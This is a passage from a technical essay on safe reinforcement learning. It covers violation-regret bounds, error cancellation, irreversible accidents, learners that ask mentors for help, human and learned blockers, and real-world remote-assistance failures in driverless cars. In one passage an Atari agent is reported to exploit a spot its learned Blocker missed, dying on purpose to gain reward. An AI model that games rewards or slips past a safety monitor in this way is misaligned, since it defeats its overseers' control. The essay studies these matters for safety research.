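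If the leftover is positive and doesn't shrink, it adds a linear term to the bound. If it averages 0.01 per episode, it adds 10 accidents to the bound after 1,000 episodes, 100 after 10,000 and 10,000 after a million. From about episode 40,000, this term exceeds the total the schedule allows, and the bound permits a constant accident rate indefinitely.

Designers could fix this by also tightening the cap on how much each update can change the policy. The harmful part of the leftover is proportional to the square root of the cap, so if the cap shrank in proportion to 1/t, that part would shrink in proportion to 1/√t, like the schedule. The total would then grow with the square root of t even if the critic did not reduce it, but it could still be very large, and the policy would change more and more slowly. Bharadhwaj and colleagues keep the cap fixed.

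Even with the leftover gone, the bound is of little use for runs of a realistic length. Suppose a simplified version of the block task has 1,000 combinations of state and action, and the unknown constant in the bound is 1. After 1,000 episodes of 500 steps, the bound is about 22,000 accidents, but a block can topple only once per episode, so there can't be more than 1,000. The bound becomes smaller than the number of episodes only after 500,000 episodes. In the real task, positions and speeds vary continuously, so the number of combinations is infinite.

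The experiments provide no evidence about the schedule either, because Bharadhwaj and colleagues kept the limit constant within each run.

### When safe episodes cancel dangerous ones

Violation regret also has a problem, because safe episodes can cancel out unsafe ones. Suppose the limit is 3%, and the arm uses a policy with an accident probability of 6% in one episode and stands still in the next. The first episode is three percentage points over the limit and the second is three points under it, so the total is zero. The arm can repeat this pattern forever, breaking the limit in every second episode, and the total will return to zero each time it stands still.

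Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, call this "error cancellations" and define a stricter count that ignores any unused allowance:

strict violation regret = sum over episodes of max(0, accident probability − χ)

In the two-episode example, the strict total is 0.03. After 1,000 episodes it is 15, while the ordinary total is still zero.

Unlike the ordinary total, a strict total that grows sublinearly guarantees that most episodes are close to the limit or below it. For example, if the strict total after 10,000 episodes is 10, at most 1,000 of those episodes can have exceeded the limit by more than one percentage point.

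This may not matter for toppled blocks. The alternating arm topples about 30 blocks in 1,000 episodes, as does an arm that stays at 3% throughout. In general, the expected number of accidents equals the limit times the number of episodes, plus the ordinary violation regret. If the designers care only about the technician's time, a bound on the ordinary violation regret is enough.

The strict count can differ even between two arms that do almost the same thing. In the earlier example, a slow push topples 1% of blocks and a fast push topples 6%. One arm makes the fast push in exactly two of every five episodes, and another picks it at random with a probability of 40%. Both topple about 30 blocks in 1,000 episodes. The first arm has a strict violation regret of 12, because each of its 400 fast episodes is three percentage points over the limit. The second has none, because its single policy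 has an accident probability exactly at the 3% limit.

Cancellation is a danger when the learner can save up a large allowance. Suppose the arm stands still for 970 episodes and then uses a policy that always topples the block for the next 30. The ordinary total is zero, so someone who monitors only that figure would see nothing wrong until the allowance ran out. The strict total is 29.1. Anyone who relies on the arm in the last 30 episodes has no protection, even though the average is within the limit.

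Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, make the same point about a vehicle, which can't make up for crashing into a wall in one episode by driving too cautiously in the next. They add that reward can cancel too, because a policy that breaks the limit may earn more than the best safe policy, and this surplus offsets the shortfall from overly cautious episodes. A learner that alternates between unsafe and overly cautious policies can therefore have zero regret for both reward and safety without ever using a good policy.

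Real algorithms behave like this. With an adjustable penalty for accidents, the arm keeps switching between fast and slow pushes. The average over all episodes approaches the best safe policy, but individual policies may not. Müller and colleagues therefore attribute cancellation to how these algorithms work, not to a weakness in the proofs about them.

Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms and could prove a strict bound for only two. Those two solve a *linear program* before every episode to calculate the best policy for the whole task at once under all the constraints. Both assume that costs are as low as the data allow, so they break the limit while they learn, but their strict violation regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. The linear program quickly becomes too large. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 500 steps per episode, the lighter of the two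 algorithms must solve for about five million unknowns each time.

The other two algorithms use adjustable fines, which need far less computation and are the basis of many practical methods. Efroni and colleagues could bound only the ordinary regret of these two algorithms and left open whether a strict bound was possible.

Müller and colleagues proved that it is. Their algorithm rewards the learner for spreading its choices over several actions, so the policy shifts gradually instead of jumping between extremes. It also pulls the fine towards zero at every update:

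new λ = (1 − step size × τ) × old λ + step size × (measured accident rate − χ)

The number τ sets the strength of the pull. These changes damp the swings, so the current policy settles down as well as the average. They also leave a small permanent error, because the fine stops changing when the accident rate exceeds the limit by τ × λ. In the example with the two pushes, the fine settles near 20, so with τ = 0.0001 the arm ends up with an accident rate of 3.2% instead of 3%. A smaller τ reduces this error but damps the swings more slowly, so the designers have to match τ to the length of the run.

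Müller and colleagues prove that, with suitably chosen parameters, strict regret grows sublinearly for both reward and safety. The proof covers tasks with a limited number of states and actions, and it requires that a strictly safe policy exist, though the learner doesn't need to know it. In simple simulated tasks, strict regret grew sublinearly with the damping but not without it. Two earlier methods had also achieved sublinear strict regret, but according to Müller and colleagues neither was efficient, and one had an exponentially growing running time.

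### Counting every unsafe step

When the cost can take values between 0 and 1, the strict count still lets low-cost steps offset high-cost ones within an episode. Suppose the designers measure how far the block leans, with 0 for upright and 1 for flat on the table, and want it to stay below 0.2, or 18 degrees. If they limit only the total over a 500-step episode, the limit is 500 × 0.2 = 100. A block that leans at 27 degrees for two steps and stands upright for the rest scores 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, far below the limit, although it nearly fell.

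Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, count every step separately:

step-wise violation = sum over all steps of max(0, cost of the state − threshold)

The leaning block now scores 2 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.2, and upright steps cannot reduce that. The aim is also stricter than a limit on average cost, because an acceptable policy must have zero probability of entering a state above the threshold.

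Their algorithm begins by treating every state and action as safe. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It marks a state as unsafe if the average measured cost, minus an allowance for noise, is above the threshold.
2. It works backwards from the end of the episode and also marks any state in which every action has led to a marked state at least once.
3. It chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among the actions that have never led to a marked state.

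In a marked state, the algorithm finds no action that is certain to be safe, so it chooses actions there by reward alone. This is a poor rule when a block is already tilting, because one push may be much more likely than another to keep it from falling.

Xiong and colleagues prove that, apart from a fixed amount, the total violation grows roughly with √(number of states × number of steps). They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general if its expected shortfall in reward is always below about 4% of the maximum possible reward. In some environment, the expected violation of any such algorithm must grow at this rate. The condition on reward is necessary because a learner that does nothing may avoid violations altogether.

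The total stops growing with the length of the run if every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some amount g. The algorithm's formula for noise implies that it needs at most about 8 × L ÷ g² visits to recognise an unsafe state, where L is a slowly growing logarithm. Each visit to a state that exceeds the threshold by only g adds g to the total, so such a state contributes about 8 × L ÷ g before the algorithm starts avoiding it.

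For example, with 100 states, 10,000 episodes and a 5% chance of error, L is about 17. A state that exceeds the threshold by 0.5 takes about 540 visits to recognise and contributes about 270 to the total. One that exceeds it by 0.1 takes about 13,400 visits and contributes about 1,340. If unsafe states can be arbitrarily close to the threshold, the number of visits needed has no upper limit, and the total can keep growing with the square root. The hard environments in the lower bound must be of this kind.

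These figures are finite, but they grow with the logarithm L, which rises with the planned number of episodes. Planning for a million episodes instead of 10,000 would increase them by about 27%. The fixed amount, which covers the occasions when an action leads to a state it has never led to before, can also be very large. In a tiny task with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, there can be 4,000 such occasions. The formula allows 40,000 units of violation for them, as much as in 4,000 episodes spent entirely in the worst possible states.

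The block example has a clear gap if the only signal is whether the block has toppled. The learner can recognise a toppled block without statistics, and one fall is enough for it to rule out that push in that state. But it therefore treats a push that fails once in a million times like one that always fails. If every push carries some tiny risk, the learner will eventually rule them all out and the arm will stand still.

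### Finding every unsafe action in finite time

Castellano and colleagues explain why avoiding accidents can be easier than maximising reward. A learner that compares two pushes with similar rewards may need any number of tries to find the better one, and its regret keeps growing. To avoid accidents, it only needs to know whether a push can ever topple the block, and one accident is enough to show that it can.

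They measure *exposure*, the number of times the learner uses an unsafe action, whether or not an accident follows. For their learner that drops an action after its first accident, the expected exposure is at most the sum of 1/μ over the unsafe actions, where μ is each action's accident probability. If six of twenty pushes are unsafe and each of the six topples the block at least 10% of the time, the expected exposure is at most 60.

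Castellano and colleagues also bound how long the search takes. If the arm picks at random among the pushes it hasn't dropped, it finds all six unsafe ones within about 332 tries on average, and within about 1,330 tries with 95% probability. If the unsafe pushes topple the block only one time in 1,000, the average rises to as much as 33,000 tries. There are still at most six accidents, but the last may come very late. The learner can't know it has found every unsafe push unless somebody tells it how small μ can be.

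If the designers tolerate a low accident rate, the number of accidents can be infinite even when exposure is finite. The learner eventually stops making pushes that are too dangerous, but it keeps toppling blocks at the accident rate of the pushes that remain.

Tasks with several steps are harder, because an action may cause damage only later. The learner then rules out an action if it has caused damage directly or has led to a state in which it has already ruled out every action. Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples needed to find all unsafe combinations of state and action is at most

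(longest delay + 1) × combinations ÷ smallest transition probability × log(combinations + 1)

With 1,000 combinations, a delay of up to five steps and a probability of at least 10% for every possible transition, the bound is about 415,000 samples. If some transitions have a probability of only 0.1%, it rises to about 41 million. Castellano and colleagues describe the bound as loose, so the true number may be much smaller.

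The proof assumes that the learner can try any action in any state at any time. In a simulator, somebody can place the block at a tilt of 20 degrees and test a push from there. A real arm has to get the block into that position first, which may cause an accident.

### All the violations at the start

A finite total is more useful if the designers know when the violations will happen, because they can supervise the learner during that period. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a result for learners that pursue several rewards at once. The learner knows that a strictly safe policy exists but not what it is. It begins with an estimation phase in which it ignores reward and only tries to reduce cost. With high probability, all violations happen in this phase, and every later policy keeps its expected cost within the limit.

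The learner keeps a running total of how far its cost was below the limit in each episode. The phase ends when this total passes a threshold, which means the evidence of safety is strong enough. If the learner has learned to be safe, the total grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while the threshold grows only a little faster than the square root of that number, so the total must eventually pass it. The learner's safe policy is then to choose at random, before each episode, one of the policies it used during the phase.

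How long this takes depends on the margin, which is how far below the limit the safest possible policy is. For a single constraint on the total cost of an episode, the length of the phase is at most roughly

steps⁴ × states² × actions ÷ margin²

With 10 steps, 10 states, 4 actions and a margin of 0.03, the formula gives about 4.4 billion episodes, even without its constants and logarithms, which is more than anyone could supervise on a robot. With a margin of 5, which is possible when costs can add up to 10 per episode, it gives 160,000. As with the other finite bounds, the actual phase may be far shorter, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

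A known safe policy removes these violations. If the designers know the policy but not its accident rate, the learner starts by repeating it, as in Liu and colleagues' method. Suppose the safe policy is a slow push that topples 1% of blocks, the limit is 3%, and the learner records whether the block has toppled only at the end of each episode. For a run of a million episodes with a 5% chance of error, the formula allows up to about 364,000 repetitions.

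If the designers also know the accident rate, the learner can explore from the first episode. For example, the arm's accident rate is zero when it stands still. With a 3% limit, Li and colleagues' method would make the arm stand still with 97% probability in the first episode and act at random otherwise. Even if acting at random always topples the block, the overall accident probability is only 3%, so the violation is zero by the strict count. But the arm makes this draw before the episode begins, so whenever it doesn't draw standing still, it spends the whole episode on a policy that may be certain to fail.

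## Accidents that cannot be undone

A total number of accidents that grows with the square root of training time still has no upper limit. This may be acceptable if an accident only topples some blocks. But if the first accident destroys the robot, it never reaches the later part of training, when accidents are rarer.

Suppose the designers limit the accident probability in episode t to 0.03/√t, which starts at 3% and falls to 0.03% by episode 10,000. If the learner's risk is exactly at this limit, its chance of getting through n episodes without an accident is

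(1 − 0.03/√1) × (1 − 0.03/√2) × … × (1 − 0.03/√n)

This product, the chance of having had no accident so far, is about 16% after 1,000 episodes and 0.3% after 10,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. The learner has a chance of surviving forever only if its accident probabilities add up to a finite total. If the limit on the accident probability in episode t is 0.03/t², the probabilities add up to about 0.05, and the chance of never having an accident is about 95%. As before, no realistic amount of testing could confirm such a strict limit.

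Some definitions of regret also forgive fatal mistakes. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes a common one that compares the learner in each episode with the best policy from wherever the learner now is. A crashed helicopter does as well as any crashed helicopter can, so it has no further regret. Kosoy adds that algorithms with sublinear regret in this sense, across sufficiently general environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. (A trap is a state that permanently lowers what the learner can achieve.)

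### Two doors

An example adapted from Kosoy shows why better algorithms alone can't solve this problem. A robot stands in a corridor with two identical doors. One door leads to a reward of 1 point per round forever, and the other leads to a shaft where the robot can never earn anything again. The robot can also stay safely in the corridor, but there it earns nothing and learns nothing about the doors.

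Let q be the probability that the robot ever opens a door. However it chooses, in at least one of the two arrangements it falls down the shaft with probability at least q/2 and reaches the reward with probability at most q/2. If q is 1, the risk of falling in that arrangement is at least 50%. If q is 0.1, the risk can be as low as 5%, but the chance of reaching the reward is then at most 5% too. The robot is certain to survive in both arrangements only if it never opens a door, and then it never reaches the reward.

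This is a version of the "Heaven or Hell problem". The robot needs information from outside, such as a map or a person who knows which door is safe.

### The danger of trying everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that one goal less demanding than low regret from the start is still too dangerous for the robot.

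They measure the value of a policy as its expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, with probability 1, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate,

best possible value from the current situation − value of the agent's own policy → 0

A *weakly* asymptotically optimal agent only has to bring the average of this gap over time to zero. Both versions measure the gap from the agent's current situation, so a robot at the bottom of the shaft counts as optimal.

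The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly optimal agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or what Cohen and colleagues call "incapacitated", meaning unable to destroy itself.

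The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose a robot keeps finding itself on a roof but jumps off only five times in its whole existence.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the sixth jump, after which every reward is the maximum forever. The robot's experience is the same in both worlds, so it behaves the same in both.
3. In the second world, the robot is always one jump away from the highest possible value but never makes that jump. Its own value stays clearly below the maximum, because the real world contains no heaven. The gap never closes, so the robot isn't asymptotically optimal after all.
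4. The same reasoning applies to any other number of jumps and any other behaviour. An asymptotically optimal robot must therefore try everything infinitely often in situations that keep recurring.
5. If destruction stays accessible, some behaviour destroys the robot with a probability of at least ε on each try. The chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)^k. With ε at 1%, that is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000.

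For weakly optimal agents, the result is slightly weaker, because it covers only situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

"Incapacitated" can sound worse than it is, because a robot might become unable to destroy itself simply by putting a railing around the roof. Cohen and colleagues accept that a chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but they argue that a person or an autopilot would lose a great deal of ability that way. This seems right for a car, since one that cannot crash whatever its controller does probably cannot drive on ordinary roads.

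The theorem also covers only asymptotically optimal agents, which must do well in every computable world, however absurd. One of its three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to. Most practical learners don't aim for this kind of optimality, so the theorem doesn't imply that they will destroy themselves. It does show that designers should not want asymptotic optimality in a dangerous world.

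An agent that gives up this optimality may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that weighs each possible world by its probability and chooses between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever, which the agent initially considers 50% likely. Trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it gives 0 forever rises to 99%. One more try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent sticks with the first action and never finds out if the second starts giving 1 at step 200.

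### Asking somebody who knows

An agent can avoid some of these losses if a person does the exploring. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot by watching. Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over control goes to zero. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, who need not be an expert.

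The experiment with Mentee used a 10 × 10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of being a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The proof doesn't guarantee that Mentee is safe overall, because the agent can still destroy itself while following its own plan if it wrongly believes that the plan is safe.

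Kosoy deals with this danger by having the robot check every action before taking it. The robot starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world works and how an advisor behaves. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans the best actions for it. It takes a planned action only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act and updates its beliefs.

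Asking the advisor solves the two-door problem with a single question. The robot cannot tell by itself whether either door is safe, so it asks. Because the advisor never opens a fatal door, the robot drops the hypothesis that the right door is fatal when the advisor opens it.

In every state, Kosoy's advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and it must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability. An advisor that picks the best action 1% of the time and otherwise chooses randomly among safe ones is good enough, and the robot can learn to do far better than it. If the robot plans 16 times further ahead, Kosoy's bound on the average shortfall per step halves, while the number of questions roughly doubles. But with ten times as many hypotheses, the bound on the shortfall is more than 30 times as large, and a realistic robot would need an enormous number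 of hypotheses.

### Surviving every round

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the usual sum of rewards with a product:

chance of avoiding catastrophe in round 1 × chance in round 2 × … × chance in round T

Regret here is the mentor's overall chance of survival minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero as the planned run gets longer.

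The learner never observes its risk and learns only by asking the mentor, so it needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume *local generalisation*: if the learner copies what the mentor did in another situation, its extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. For example, a push the mentor demonstrated at one spot on the table should be about as safe a centimetre further along. The hidden rubber mat would violate this assumption if the learner described situations only by position, but not if its description included friction.

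This is still not enough. Suppose one feature describes every situation, and its range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one tells the learner nothing about the other sections. If the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, it has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. When L is 1, a wrong guess adds only 0.0025% to the risk on average. But the learner makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of survival is less than one in 50,000, while the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any learner that asks questions in a share of rounds that goes to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

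To rule out such cases, they also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Their algorithm occasionally queries the mentor at random and gives less weight to candidate policies that disagree with the answers, which limits how often the learner is wrong. It also queries the mentor whenever no sufficiently similar earlier query supports the action it is about to take, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

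Regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question both go to zero, but very slowly when many numbers describe each situation, as with a camera image, which contains thousands. Without the constants and logarithms in the bounds, a learner with a million rounds asks in about 10% of them if one number describes each situation, and in about 72% if ten do. With ten numbers, halving the bound on regret takes about two million times as many rounds.

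*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to learners that must earn reward as well as survive. The learner and the mentor start in the same state and then act separately, so a learner that falls down the shaft is compared with a mentor who didn't. Total regret and the number of questions are both sublinear, even with infinitely many possible states. For a million rounds and ten features, the bound on questions falls to about 53% of rounds. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting with recorded data, so that the learner doesn't have to ask about every kind of situation.

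| Method | What the helper must do | What the learner must have |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues' Mentee | Explore safely; it need not be an expert | A list of possible worlds and mentor policies that includes the true ones |
| Kosoy's method | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take the best action | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one |
| Plaut and colleagues' method, 2024 | Follow a fixed policy, ideally one that is almost always safe | A known family of policies and a reliable measure of similarity |
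| Plaut and colleagues' method, 2025 | Follow a fixed policy; the learner aims to match its reward | The same, and a full view of the current state |

The measure of similarity is hard to get right in practice. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of deciding when an agent should ask for help in CoinRun, a video game in which agents often learn the wrong goal. Asking for help consistently improved the results. But when the decision relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. The internal state apparently contained no information about the coin the agent was supposed to collect, so it could hardly show that something about the coin had changed.

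### A person who blocks dangerous actions

If learners are bad at knowing when to ask for help, a person can watch them and decide when to step in. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame, replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

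In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The agent could score more points in this game by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. After 16 million frames, it learned to do this in the top right corner of the screen, where an early Blocker did not detect the danger. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

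The Blocker has to stay in place even after the agent has learned the game. In Pong, a trained agent still attempted a catastrophic action about once per 100 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both learning and random choices. They concluded that the network gradually lost what it had learned about how bad catastrophes were once they no longer occurred.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour as

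time per observation × observations per dangerous one × dangerous examples needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. The agent still attempted catastrophes often at this stage. If it had done so only once in 100,000 observations, the same job would have taken about 110 days. Supervision therefore takes longer when the learner is already fairly safe. If the arm tips a block once in 1,000 pushes and each push takes a minute, collecting 120 examples takes 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

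Blocking also works only if the person can recognise the danger in time. Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down and chose catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment.

Later methods learn more from each intervention. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) treat the moments when the person doesn't step in as evidence that the learner is doing well enough. In real and simulated driving, about one minute of human control was enough to teach the learner to avoid collisions, though the person also had to watch the rest of the time.

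*UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that most such systems still rely on the operator to monitor the agent and decide when to intervene. It gives these jobs to a second learned agent, which decides when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control. A person can still override it. This saves labour, but the second agent could miss unfamiliar dangers, as the Blocker did in Road Runner.

### When the helper is slow, absent or wrong

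The theorems assume that the helper answers before the learner has to act. In December 2025, answers took too long for some of Waymo's driverless taxis when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), saw this as an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

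Such a backlog can form even if cars rarely ask questions on average, because one unusual event can put every car in an unfamiliar situation at once. If ten helpers each need 30 seconds per answer and 200 cars ask at the same moment, the last car waits ten minutes for its answer. Waiting is safe in the two-door corridor, but a car that stops on a road to wait can block an ambulance.

Helpers also cost money, and there may not be enough of them. After investigating seven companies in 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that self-driving car companies still rely on remote workers to get their cars through difficult situations. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every AI system can have a human supervisor, and they study learners that have none but can always abstain safely. They prove that a learner that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite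 expected regret when extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. Their cautious algorithm achieves sublinear regret when situations come independently from a fixed distribution. But like the methods with a mentor, it learns very slowly when situations have many features. It also gains no information by abstaining, so it may never learn to handle the situations it avoids.

A wrong answer from a remote worker can be worse than no answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker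 answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. There was no crash.

Kosoy's guarantee holds only if the advisor never makes a fatal mistake. Plaut and colleagues' guarantees allow for an imperfect mentor, but ensure only that the learner will do nearly as well as that mentor. If a helper gives a fatal answer once in 1,000 questions, a learner that asks 1,000 questions has a 63% chance of receiving at least one fatal answer. A learner that stores the answers may also repeat a mistake in similar situations without asking again.

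Designers could require the car and the helper to agree before the car does something it considers risky. In Austin, the car might then have stayed where it was if it thought the object was probably a school bus. But the car would also have to wait whenever it was wrong and the helper was right, which is when it most needs help.

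## Whether safer learning is slower

A car that waits for a second opinion loses time, and most other precautions also seem likely to slow learning. Avoiding fast pushes can hold a robot arm back in three ways. The arm may need more episodes to learn the same policy. It may end up with a lower reward because the highest-reward push breaks the accident limit. Or it may never try some part of the table where a better push is possible. More training makes up for slow learning, but it can't recover reward that the limit rules out or find a push that the arm never tries.

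### The convergence bound for CSC

Bharadhwaj and colleagues address speed in their Theorem 2. It bounds the shortfall, meaning the best possible reward minus the reward of the current policy. After T updates, with probability at least 1 − ω,

shortfall ≤ log(number of actions) ÷ (ηT) + 1 ÷ ((1 − γ)²T) + K × (sum of all penalties λ so far) ÷ (ηT)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and λ is the adjustable penalty for risk. The first two terms also apply to a learner with no safety constraint, so the third is the price of caution. K is at most

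(1 − χ) + 4 × √(2δ) × γ ÷ (1 − γ)²

where δ caps the change in policy at each update. A stricter limit χ makes K larger, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that it slows convergence.

At the published settings, the second part of K is about 5,600. Tightening the limit from 10% to zero raises K by 0.002%, from 5,601.2 to 5,601.3.

Even this small effect comes from a loose step in the proof. An earlier line contains 2χ, so a stricter limit lowers the bound there. The proof then replaces 2χ with 2 − χ, which is larger whenever χ is below two thirds. The step is valid, since an upper bound can always be raised, but it means that a stricter limit now raises the bound.

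In an appendix, Bharadhwaj and colleagues add that the third term can be negative, because the proof subtracts the critic's overestimate of risk. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.05, they calculate that this happens for any δ above 0.00000001, and they use δ = 0.01. A negative term would mean that the safety constraint speeds learning up, but the calculation relies on the same impossibly large overestimate as the condition attached to Theorem 1. The theorem is therefore not good evidence that the constraint either slows learning or speeds it up.

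### Extra samples when the limit has no tolerance

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, prove a clearer result. Their learner has a simulator that returns the outcome of any action in any state on request. It has to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best policy that meets the limit. In the relaxed version of the problem, the policy's expected cost may exceed the limit by up to ε. In the strict version, it may not exceed the limit at all. Apart from logarithms, the number of samples needed is

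relaxed: states × actions ÷ ((1 − γ)³ × ε²)

strict: states × actions ÷ ((1 − γ)⁵ × ε² × margin²)

The relaxed version needs no more samples than learning without any constraint. The strict version needs more, and how many more depends on the margin, which is how far the safest possible policy stays within the limit. If the margin is 10% of the highest possible cost, the learner needs 100 times as many samples, and if it is 1%, 10,000 times as many. Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

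The extra samples are needed because the learner only has estimates of the costs, so it has to aim somewhat below the limit to be sure of meeting it. Suppose the limit is 3% of blocks toppled, the arm's best policy topples exactly 3%, and its safest topples 2%. To get down to 2.9%, the arm must use the safest policy a tenth of the time, which could lose it a tenth of its reward. If the safest policy never topples a block, a thirtieth of the time is enough. When the margin between the safest policy and the limit is small, the learner therefore has to aim very close to the limit to avoid losing much reward. That requires very precise estimates, and estimates ten times as precise take about 100 times as many samples.

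Designers can avoid the extra samples by accepting a lower reward. If they give the relaxed method a limit of 2.9% and a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, it returns a policy that stays within 3%. That policy's reward is close to the best possible under a 2.9% limit, which may be clearly lower than the best possible under a 3% limit.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) extends the result to learners that have no such simulator and must collect data episode by episode. A strict limit multiplies the bound by (steps per episode ÷ margin)², which is again a factor of 100 with 10 steps and a margin of 1. For tasks that never end, the bound in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) depends on the margin in the same way.

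These bounds limit the data needed to learn a good final policy, not the number of accidents during training. Vaswani and colleagues set no limit on how many simulated blocks their learner may topple. Liu, Li and Yang also bound the total violations during learning, but safe episodes can cancel out unsafe ones in that total.

### Stricter limits in experiments

Bharadhwaj and colleagues ran CSC with several accident limits. Stricter limits reduced accidents in every task but never eliminated them, and the reward rose more slowly. The action filter may explain part of the slower learning. With a limit of zero, the filter's threshold is never above zero, so almost no action passes. The arm usually has to take the least risky of 100 sampled actions, so it learns little about the other 99.

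With a limit of 3%, however, CSC's reward rose about as fast as that of an ordinary learner without safety measures, or faster. A strict limit can make learning slower than a loose one does, even if a moderate limit makes it no slower than having no safety measures.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL with two limits on their course with the lava pits, where random disturbances push the agent off its path. With a limit of 0.2, the agent went straight across the narrow bridge between the pits. With a limit of 0.05, it took the longer route around both pits, and did so again in repeated trials. The stricter limit lowers the final reward here, and more training wouldn't change that because the disturbances would continue.

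The detour is worthwhile only if the penalty for a fall is large enough. Suppose the agent falls off the bridge 15% of the time, and the detour prevents this but loses 30 points in extra steps. The detour is then better if the penalty for a fall is more than 200 points.

Caution lowers the final reward only if the best policy is unsafe. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the unconstrained learner's final policies for a simulated quadrotor and for a robot playing air hockey broke the constraints and performed better as a result. In other tasks, its final policy was safe. The safe method had similar final performance overall and generally learned as fast or faster.

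The same experiments provide evidence that unnecessary restrictions slow learning. When the researchers loosened the constraints of an earlier safe method, the robots had more freedom to move early in training. They learned faster in every task and performed better at the end. Violations mostly stayed the same or fell, except in the first stage of training.

### Safety Gym and its successors

Safety Gym, the 2019 benchmark by Ray and colleagues, lets researchers compare many learners on the same tasks. It has three simulated robots: a simple point, a car and a four-legged one called Doggo. Each robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no safety constraint, level 1 has some dangerous elements and level 2 has many. That makes 27 environments, 18 of them with constraints. The layout changes at random in every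 episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route.

The dangers include forbidden areas on the ground, vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each step with an unsafe contact costs 1, whatever the cause. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the experiments used a limit of 25. For safety during training, Ray and colleagues use the *cost rate*:

cost rate = total cost since the start of training ÷ total number of steps

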